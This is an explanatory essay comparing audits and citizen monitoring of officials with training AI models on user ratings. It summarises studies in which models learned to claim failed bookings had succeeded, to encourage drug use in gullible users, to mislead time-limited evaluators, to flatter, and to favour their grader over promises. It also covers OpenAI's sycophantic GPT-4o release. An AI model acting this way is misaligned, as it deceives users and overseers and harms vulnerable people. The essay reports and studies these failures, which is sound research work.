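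### Citizens monitoring clinics in Uganda

*Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) reports the most encouraging trial of citizen oversight. Local organisations in Uganda ran two rounds of village meetings to encourage people to hold their public clinics to account. According to VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?*, the trial covered 50 rural health centres and gave villagers information about their service. In programmes of this kind, the information can include how often staff are absent or medicines run out, and how the local clinic compares with others.

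A year later, people in the villages that held meetings were monitoring their clinics more closely. The working-paper version of *Power to the People* reports that many more people used the clinics, infants weighed more for their age and markedly fewer children died. If those results held generally, a few meetings could save lives in places that government inspectors rarely reach.

Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, tested the idea on a much larger scale, with less encouraging results. Their trial covered 376 Ugandan health centres and more than 14,000 households. They modelled their programme closely on the first one, according to an earlier version of the paper, *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (2019). Treatment quality and patient satisfaction improved modestly, but Raffler and colleagues found no effect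 on child deaths, other health outcomes or how many people used the clinics.

The larger trial deserves more weight because a small trial is more likely to produce a large effect by chance. If clinics vary equally in both trials, chance differences between the groups are about 2.7 times as large with 50 clinics as with 376 (the square root of 376/50). But the programme may also have worked better under the conditions of the earlier trial. Raffler and colleagues stress that results depend on how healthy people are initially, which can change within a country over time. If fewer children are dying, better clinics have fewer deaths to prevent.

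The larger trial also casts doubt on the explanation for the first trial's results. Innovations for Poverty Action, the research organisation where one of the team worked, reports no evidence that citizens monitored their clinics more closely or put more pressure on staff, yet staff behaviour improved slightly. Perhaps the staff expected closer scrutiny that never came, or responded to hearing how their clinic compared with others. If they improved only because they expected pressure from patients, the improvement may fade as they discover that patients aren't applying any.

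### How patrols and alarms compare

Olken's trial offers the fairest comparison, because he tested both methods at the same time and measured the same harm for each. Guaranteed audits reduced missing spending by about 8.5 percentage points, while invitations and comment forms reduced it by only 2 or 3 on average, if at all. The comparison still favours audits somewhat, because they went from unlikely to certain, whereas every village already had public meetings and a provincial office for complaints. For complaints, the trial therefore measured the effect of adding to existing channels, which may be much smaller than the effect of having them at all.

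The average also combines forms that worked well with forms that worked poorly. The forms sent through schools reduced theft by nearly as much as the audits did, but this estimate is less certain because it uses only half of the villages with forms. The Ugandan trials are less encouraging, because the larger programme didn't get people to complain at all.

Both methods left some harms untouched, depending on what people were watching. Audits improved the accounts and the road but not the hiring, while invitations protected wages but not materials. Missing materials may even have risen slightly as missing wages fell, especially in audited villages, though these changes could be due to chance. This is roughly what Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts. An overseer can close such gaps more easily with audits, for example by having auditors compare the wage list with officials' family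 names. Gaps left by invitations are harder to close because she can't easily give every villager a personal reason to care about materials.

In Gujarat, water pollution fell and air pollution did not rise, so the factories don't appear to have replaced one with the other. The survey measured only five water pollutants and three air pollutants, so it would not have detected sludge dumped on land.

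Audits are more expensive, but they paid for themselves in Java. Each one cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468. After allowing for villagers' time, the economic burden of taxes and the longer life of a better-built road, Olken estimates a net gain of about $250 per village. He also suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might achieve most of the benefit, since costs fall in proportion to the number of audits and deterrence may not, but the trial did not test this. For Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300, but the benefit figure depends on uncertain assumptions about the damage pollution does.

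Invitations cost far less than audits. Olken gave each village $5 or $8 per meeting for extra snacks, and the other main expenses were printing and distribution. If reducing theft is worth what his audit figures imply, a 2-point reduction would be worth about $110 per village. Invitations and forms could therefore be worthwhile even if they reduce theft much less than audits do, but the trial was too small to show whether they reduce it by that much.

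The two methods can also strengthen each other. The Javanese audits had the most effect where voters could soon remove the village head, so much of the penalty came from the public. Villagers who would never have dug up a road themselves could act on the auditors' findings.

### Agents other than road builders and factories

These audits worked on harms that an outsider can measure, for example by weighing gravel or testing waste water. But a supervisor who reviews a benefits decision or a police stop often has only the file that the caseworker or officer wrote. The Javanese auditors faced a mild version of this problem when they examined the accounts, and mostly found missing paperwork. Where an agent controls the record, audits may lead the agent to keep better files without improving the decisions.

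The results also depend on foresight, because village officials changed their behaviour after only an announcement. An agent that adapts only through experience or selection would not do this. If developers audit an AI model but don't use the findings in training, they may learn about its faults without creating any training pressure to remove them.

The effects could also weaken over time. The Javanese officials faced the new audits on a single project, and the Gujarat reform lasted two years. Olken warns that officials who meet the same auditors repeatedly may learn to bribe them and suggests rotating auditors often. Duflo and colleagues raise the same concern about the colleges that repeated the measurements. With more time, agents could also learn which harms the auditors never check. Officials in Java began hiring more of their relatives within a single building season.

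## Experiments with AI models trained on feedback

Researchers can train copies of an AI model on different feedback and read everything each copy writes. A comparable experiment on the Los Angeles police department would require running it twice, with the same officers and different complaint rules, which is impossible. Researchers also know facts that an overseer usually lacks, such as whether a task really succeeded.

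Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The researchers repeated the training after each round of conversations.

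The simulated users made four kinds of request. Some discussed a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, as they might with a therapist. Some wanted to book something, such as a flight. Some were undecided about a harmful activity, such as smoking. Others asked about politics in a way that revealed their own views.

At the start, the model behaved well in almost all of these conversations. Within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and theft, leaving out the dangers of harmful choices, and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It had often agreed with users' political views from the beginning, and now it agreed with even the most extreme ones.

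### How the model learned to hide a failed booking

The booking test is the clearest of the four, because it has a definite fact to hide. It works like this.

1. A simulated user asks the model to book a ticket.
2. The model calls a booking tool, which returns an error. The user can't see the tool or the error.
3. The model replies, and the user rates the reply. If the reply mentions the error, the rating is usually bad.
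4. Training makes replies that mention the error less likely.

Instead, the model claimed that the booking had gone through, suggested that the trip might be a bad idea, or carried on as if nothing had happened and asked the user for more details. The false claim of success is alarm suppression, and it makes the harm worse because it hides the error from a user who could otherwise try another website.

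Williams and colleagues then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This stopped the model being trained from learning to lie about bookings. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

A user whose ticket doesn't exist will find out at the airport at the latest, but a user who decides to stay at home may never learn that the tool failed. The filter therefore shifted the harm to a form that is much harder to discover. It may still have done some good, since missing a trip is probably better than travelling to the airport for nothing.

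Every booking in the test fails, so an honest answer cannot please the user. In a real service most bookings would succeed, and the model would have fewer failures to hide. But it would have the same incentive to hide the failures that did occur, which is when users need the truth.

### When only 2 per cent of users reward bad advice

Few people who confide in a therapist would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with two groups of users. One group had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users gave good ratings to answers that offered such encouragement. The other users came across as independent and rewarded sound advice.

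Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the model learned to pick them out and encourage them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the description did not mention gullibility, because other differences between the groups were enough to tell them apart.

Even when most users prefer sound advice, training can teach a model to encourage the few who want encouragement instead. Suppose 98 per cent of users like sound advice, 2 per cent like encouragement, and each user gives 1 point to an answer they like and 0 to any other. A model that gives everybody sound advice earns an average of 0.98, and one that encourages everybody earns 0.02. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each the answer it likes earns 1.00. This is only 0.02 more than sound advice earns, but training favours it, and the 98 per cent have nothing to complain about because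 they still get sound advice.

The usual safeguards helped less than Williams and colleagues expected. When they mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, harmful behaviour fell only slightly. Filters worked better in some settings, but no version worked well in all of them. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

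Public tests also did not detect much of the change. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users who should be corrected. When 2 per cent of users were gullible, the difference in scores disappeared completely. Adding safety examples improved the scores, but most of the harmful advice in the therapy setting remained. The tests use general questions, which rarely contain the cues that trigger the bad advice. To find it, an inspector would have to sample conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer has.

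### What simulated users can and cannot show

Experiments with simulated users can show that a training method will exploit a weakness in the ratings if one exists, how quickly this happens, and how rare the weakness can be and still be exploited. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has more than three times as many parameters as the Llama model, so the finding doesn't seem to be specific to one model.

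Experiments with simulated users can't show how many real people have the weakness that training exploits, or how real people would behave next. A simulated user disappears after one or two messages, whereas a real user whose ticket doesn't exist will come back angry. Simulated users who were undecided about a harmful activity always enjoyed it if they went ahead, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. A language model playing a user may also respond well to things that no person would, and training could exploit that too.

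Williams and colleagues reply that their argument holds even if only a small minority of users give ratings of this kind. This reply is more convincing for the booking result than for the therapy result, which depends entirely on the users' characters. The booking result depends little on them, because even a sensible user cannot see a failed call to a booking tool.

Training on real users would have been expensive and probably unethical, because it would have meant repeatedly releasing a harmful model to them. Some evidence comes instead from deployed products, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Researchers can also train a model without releasing it to the public, then pay volunteers to judge its work.

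### Evaluators who miss more mistakes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on two tasks with known right answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators on both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

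The training signals were modelled on how people judge such work. For reading, one signal came from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the model received a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

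After the models were trained on feedback, evaluators approved more of the models' work, but the work was barely more accurate. The evaluators also caught far fewer of the wrong answers.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers caught before training | Wrong answers caught after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 53% | 30% |
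| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 59% | 35% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 70% | 52% |

Evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9 per cent to 58.5 per cent after the model was trained with the signal based on judgements of arguments. They were choosing between two answers, so this was worse than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work as the original model's. In the reading task they used the full three minutes with both models, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model had become better at making up plausible evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer, whereas the original model sometimes contradicted itself. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read and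 often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Nobody had rewarded the models for deceiving anyone. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their work was correct. These models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often, so the problem was the training signal, not reinforcement learning itself.

The three-minute limit surely matters, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, which take most people about fifteen minutes to read. Evaluators with more time might have caught many of the mistakes. But people who rate chatbots often spend a minute or less on an answer, so three minutes is a reasonably fair test of ordinary ratings.

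### Advice that pleases one side of a quarrel

Wen's evaluators wanted the truth and failed to find it, but people who ask for personal advice may be happier with something other than the truth. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what people think of advice that takes their side, and what they do with it, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 widely used models with human advisers. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed their actions 51 per cent of the time on average.

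Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effects. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of the quarrels and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with an AI model over eight turns.

In the live conversations, participants who had talked to the supportive model rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, at 43 to 62 per cent for being in the right and 21 to 28 per cent for willingness to mend the relationship. In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received support.

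Participants still rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the supportive model more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

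The other person in the quarrel is a voiceless party. He may lose an apology or a friend because of a conversation he doesn't know about and can't rate. The supportive replies were also less likely to mention him or consider his point of view. A developer who trains on users' ratings would be measuring only one side's satisfaction.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues are good evidence about what users reward, but weaker evidence about harm. They measured what participants intended to do, not whether they made up with anyone. They included no neutral reply for comparison, so the difference may have come partly from criticism making people more apologetic, not only from support making them less so. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. That doubt is much smaller for the imagined quarrels, where the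 forum had already blamed the participant's side.

### How strongly ratings favour agreement

If people prefer support even when they are in the wrong, training on their ratings ought to produce flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for this preference in three large collections of human ratings that researchers use for training: Chatbot Arena; HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, in which paid workers chose the more helpful answer; and Community Alignment, with ratings from people in five countries.

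An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the one that agreed less in 24.9 per cent, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, and ties were the most common result in all three. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, for instance about a fact.

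Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the ratings give only weak support to the idea that people teach models to flatter them. But in one large exception to the averages, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points when users made unjustified claims about morals or relationships. Such cases most resemble the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied. The margin for such claims was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The results seem to depend a lot on who gives the ratings and what the developer asks them to judge.

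A weak preference in the ratings could still have a large effect after training, since 2 per cent of users were enough to cause one in the therapy experiment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the three collections, so they can't say how much flattery each would produce.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models on feedback from an AI judge that follows written criteria, which developers often use in place of human raters. They had a model write criteria for 20 values that sound desirable, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and for the opposite of each. Some of the criteria openly rewarded flattery. Those for social harmony, for example, favoured answers that avoided correcting users who were wrong about the facts.

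After 1,000 steps of training, models trained for the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases, while models trained for their opposites did so in 36.9 per cent. The gap grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at the end, so longer training might have widened it further. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

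### Telling the model about the user

The largest effect that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found on inappropriate agreement came from describing the user in the prompt, which requires no training. Many assistants now store facts about a user and add them to each new request. When a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone can't be the cause.

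The models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement. Without any profile, they did so 34 per cent of the time with these users and 14 per cent of the time with users who seemed open to disagreement. A caseworker who gives in only to people likely to complain would show the same pattern.

These results show that information about a user can change how readily a model contradicts them. A model trained on ratings would need that kind of information to treat gullible users differently. The results don't prove that ratings caused the pattern, and the percentages don't describe everyday use, because the users were invented and the tests contained unusually many claims that needed correcting.

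### Which stage of training teaches models to give in

A language model begins as a base model, which learns only to continue text. Developers then usually train it to imitate examples of good answers, and after that to produce answers that people or AI judges prefer. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions to test 13 versions of open models from different stages.

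They separated two things that earlier studies had often mixed together, namely how strongly a user's suggestion influences a model and how sure the model was beforehand. A model's lead is the logarithm of the probability it gives its own answer, minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the suggested one. The influence of a suggestion, which they call the push, is

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it.

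Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 and the suggested answer 0.1, while another gives them 0.5 and 0.3. Measured as differences in natural log probability, their own answers lead by 2.1 and 0.5. If the suggestion reduces both leads by 1, only the second model changes its answer. A model that rarely changes its answer may therefore just be more confident.

Base models already gave weight to a claim placed before the question, and they gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. Ratings can't have caused this, because base models aren't trained on them. It also isn't obviously a fault, since professors are right more often.

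The results differed for capitulation, which Yao and colleagues tested by letting each model answer and then objecting without giving a reason or an alternative. Base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training dropped correct answers more often than its base model did. When the objection named an alternative, most of the further-trained versions gave up confident answers nearly as readily as uncertain ones, which looks more like compliance than reconsideration.

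Two of the later versions had only been trained to imitate examples and had not yet been trained on preferences, but they also gave in more than their base models. Ratings may make capitulation worse, but they can't be its only source, unless the examples themselves came from models that had learned from ratings.

All of these models were small, and larger ones may give in to users less often. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, then asked again as a user who preferred the opposite of the model's usual answer. More capable models reversed their answers less often, with rates ranging from 5 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 56 per cent for the much smaller Mistral-7B. Both answers were defensible, so the results are little evidence of how the models respond when a user is plainly wrong.

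### Models that come to side with their grader

The experiments so far don't show whether a model has any notion of the rater it pleases. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o3 for something closer to foresight. They used copies of the model saved at different points during one run of reinforcement learning, which aimed to make it more capable and included no safety training.

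Højmark and colleagues studied the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. When the grader rewards what developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intentions. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task no matter what and company leaders who insisted on honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Neither set contained examples of a model acting on these preferences.

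Each copy then received a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise. A copy from late in the run broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent if they had described one that rewarded honesty. For an early copy, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

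The same change appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports, and in trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the run, the copies increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences when these conflicted with the preferences of users or company leaders, or with European law. They resolved conflicts that didn't involve the grader in much the same way throughout, so a general increase in obedience to whatever the documents described can't explain the result.

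Village officials in Java stole less after an announcement that auditors were coming. The late copies of o3 similarly changed their behaviour after reading about what the grader rewarded, before they had received any reward. An overseer may therefore be able to make a model honest just by telling it, believably, that honesty counts, but the model may stop being honest if it stops believing this.

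The evidence comes from one run of one model, and from copies that OpenAI did not release in that form. On some programming tests the trend was weak or unclear. Reading invented documents may also change a model in unintended ways. In the early copy, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its usual level, probably because both contained so much about honesty. The contrast between 87 and 9 per cent is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but its implications for models that have been through safety training are less certain.

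### Ratings given after the outcome

Users would presumably stop rewarding a false booking if they rated the assistant after the trip. Liang and colleagues tested this remedy with a model that advises shoppers. The customer needs a certain feature, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and has to ask the model which of three products has it, because only the model can see the full list of features.

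They scored each result by its value to the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scores 1 and one at twice that price scores 0.5.

Another language model simulated the customers. When it rated the advice immediately, training raised satisfaction, but the value to customers fell below zero. The adviser had learned to say that products had features they lacked. When the simulated customer learned whether the product met the requirement before rating the advice, training raised both satisfaction and value.

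Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained models.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the advice, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret, based on products returned | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have found the two models equally good, or slightly preferred the one that left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. The test also answers part of the objection to simulated users, because although the models were trained with simulated customers, real people were disappointed by one and satisfied with the other.

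However, the remedy was tested under easy conditions. Participants learned within minutes whether their product had the feature, and it was clear what the adviser had said about it. When the advice is about a career or an illness, the outcome may take years to appear and have many causes, and Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture it.

Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so an adviser that talked them out of a good purchase would not have received a lower rating later. The booking model learned to do this once a filter had stopped it from lying. To detect it, customers would have to find out what they had missed as well as what they got. Liang and colleagues also tried a version in which the simulated customers received complete information. It worked well, but a real shop would have to tell people about products they had decided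 not to buy.

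## What user ratings missed in deployed AI systems

In April 2025, OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on a small number of users. They seemed to like it, so the company released it to everyone. Four days after the release began, OpenAI started to withdraw it because it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. Outsiders can't check this account against the training records, but it is easier to believe because much of it embarrasses OpenAI.

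### How a flattering model passed its tests

OpenAI's reward for reinforcement learning combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data.

Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI now believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

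An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of *w* in the total and the main signal has the rest, training favours the flattering answer when

0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*,

which means when *w* is above one third. Now suppose that approval starts with no weight and that each of three changes adds 0.15. With one change or two, the candid answer still wins. With all three, *w* is 0.45 and the flattering answer wins, so a developer who tested the changes one at a time would see nothing wrong.

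Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of ability and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

The trial with real users couldn't fill this gap. OpenAI judges such trials by users' thumbs ratings, their choices between two answers, and how they use the model. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, so the good result was weak evidence that the new reward signal was working as intended.

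Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

Training on user ratings is a suspected but unproven cause of the flattery. OpenAI says only that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift. Training the same update without these ratings and comparing the two versions would test this, but the company reports no such comparison. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Memory is a plausible contributor, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement.

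### Complaints after the release

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and spent the weekend watching how people used it and what they said about it. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI closed by thanking everyone who had spoken up.

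User feedback therefore helped hide the problem before the release and expose it afterwards. The number of users may explain part of the difference. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 10,000 users had been annoyed enough to complain publicly, a trial with 20,000 people would have produced two complaints, which are easy to dismiss, while the full release would have produced about 50,000.

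Complaints and ratings also contain different information. A thumbs-up records a user's reaction to one exchange, usually an immediate one. Someone who complains publicly may be comparing the new version with last week's, or objecting to an answer that another user received and liked. These explanations are only plausible, because OpenAI doesn't say how much weight it gave such complaints relative to its internal data.

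The flattery was also easy to notice because it arrived all at once. If it had come in ten small steps, users would have had no recent version that was noticeably different to compare it with. Some of the behaviour OpenAI described would be unlikely to prompt a quick complaint. Someone the model encouraged to act on an angry impulse may think the advice was good, and the damage may take months to appear.

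OpenAI kept using ratings, and said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good.

More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the testing of a later model, includes a section on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) in cases users flagged. Using complaints as test cases seems safer than using them as a reward, because a developer can check whether a flagged answer was wrong before counting it against the model. But the tests can only cover mistakes that users noticed.

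### Looking for harm in 1.5 million conversations

To find harm that users don't flag, someone has to examine conversations that nobody complained about. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this for 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

People are disempowered, in the sense used here, to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Ordinary changes in behaviour don't count. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she uses GPS has lost a skill but is not disempowered.

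A transcript rarely shows a person's values or what she did next, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these results. They rated it from none to severe. In severe cases involving beliefs, the AI confirms a delusion or makes up information. In those involving value judgements, the user systematically leaves moral questions to the AI, and in those involving actions, the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

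One Claude model screened out conversations where the question was barely relevant, such as technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest. The screening removed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, so the true rates are probably a little higher than reported.

More than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a system that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

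| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that distortion had occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 190 | None detected |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 5,600 |

Only 0.076 per cent of the conversations measured had severe potential to distort beliefs. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations.

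The overall averages also hide large differences between subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with about 5 per cent on health and wellness and less than 1 per cent on software development, which accounted for some 40 per cent of all use. A developer could halve the overall rate just by attracting more programmers.

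When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, and seldom by inventing facts. These beliefs were most commonly about what another person thought or felt. In some conversations, Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof that people were persecuting the user. In others, it called a partner toxic or manipulative after hearing only the user's side. As in the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, the partner could not object.

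Users actively asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or what to write, and usually accepted the answer. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy would help but wouldn't be enough, because people were also voluntarily handing over their judgement.

### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. This held for beliefs, value judgements and actions, and across subjects.

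The distortion may not be why people liked these conversations. A user who lets Claude make many of her decisions presumably thinks well of it already, and might have approved of more cautious answers too. This is less of a concern for distorted beliefs, which are defined mainly by what the AI did. Cheng and colleagues' experiments also reduce this concern, because they assigned supportive and critical replies at random and participants still rated the supportive ones higher.

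Approval was well below average when there were signs that distortion had occurred, meaning that users seemed to have acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say that it hadn't sounded like them or that they should have trusted their intuition.

This doesn't show that ratings become reliable once people have lived with the consequences, because the result follows partly from how the researchers identified the cases. They often relied on expressions of regret, and a user who has just written that she regrets following the advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The cases also exclude anyone who sent a damaging message and never returned to Claude, and anyone who still hasn't noticed the damage.

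The exception was users who had adopted false beliefs, who kept giving above-average ratings even though some had apparently ended relationships or confronted people because of those beliefs. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret.

Ratings given later can still miss harm if users never learn that they were misled. In Liang and colleagues' study, shoppers gave lower ratings once they learned that a product lacked the feature they needed. But a person who has broken with a friend over an imaginary conspiracy may never get such a clear correction, and may take the friend's anger as further proof of the conspiracy. OpenAI's plan to put more weight on long-term satisfaction could have the same problem.

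### Whether training on feedback caused them

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the kind of model that predicts people's ratings and supplies the reward in training. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that might lead an assistant to take over the user's judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers used the preference model to choose among them.

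The more replies a preference model can choose from, the more the result reflects its preferences. Suppose half of all replies are disempowering. A preference model that always avoided them would pick one from a set of four only if all four were disempowering, which happens about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). A preference model that favoured neither kind would pick a disempowering reply half the time, regardless of the size of the set.

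The standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, was much closer to neutral. Selecting more strongly for the replies it preferred did not substantially change the rate of disempowering replies. This is evidence that such a model doesn't strongly teach Claude to take over people's judgement. But it didn't discourage such replies either, so a habit that began elsewhere in training could survive. The classifier labelled replies inconsistently, which may have hidden a modest preference in either direction.

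Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. That rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but the increase continued over several months, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any one cause.

One possible explanation is a change in which conversations people rate. Suppose 30 of 1,000 rated conversations, or 3 per cent, are potentially disempowering. If a better model then eliminates 400 simple failures that people would have rated poorly, the same 30 conversations make up 5 per cent of the remaining 600. Their share has risen by two-thirds, although the conversations themselves have not changed.

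### How users notice flattery

Some users realize that an assistant is flattering them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users, all from the second half of 2025.

The easiest sign to spot was the wording, such as praise for an ordinary question. Other users ran small tests. One gave ChatGPT weak start-up ideas and found that it supported them all. Some asked the same question in different ways to see whether the answer followed their tone, or checked the answer against another chatbot, a search engine or a book.

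Most of these tests require the user to know something already or to be able to check elsewhere. The founder could recognise the bad ideas because he had planted them. Someone who asks about his one real idea, and has no independent way to judge it, is most likely to believe and reward the praise. One user was confident in a project because of ChatGPT's encouragement, then abandoned it after realising how little that encouragement meant.

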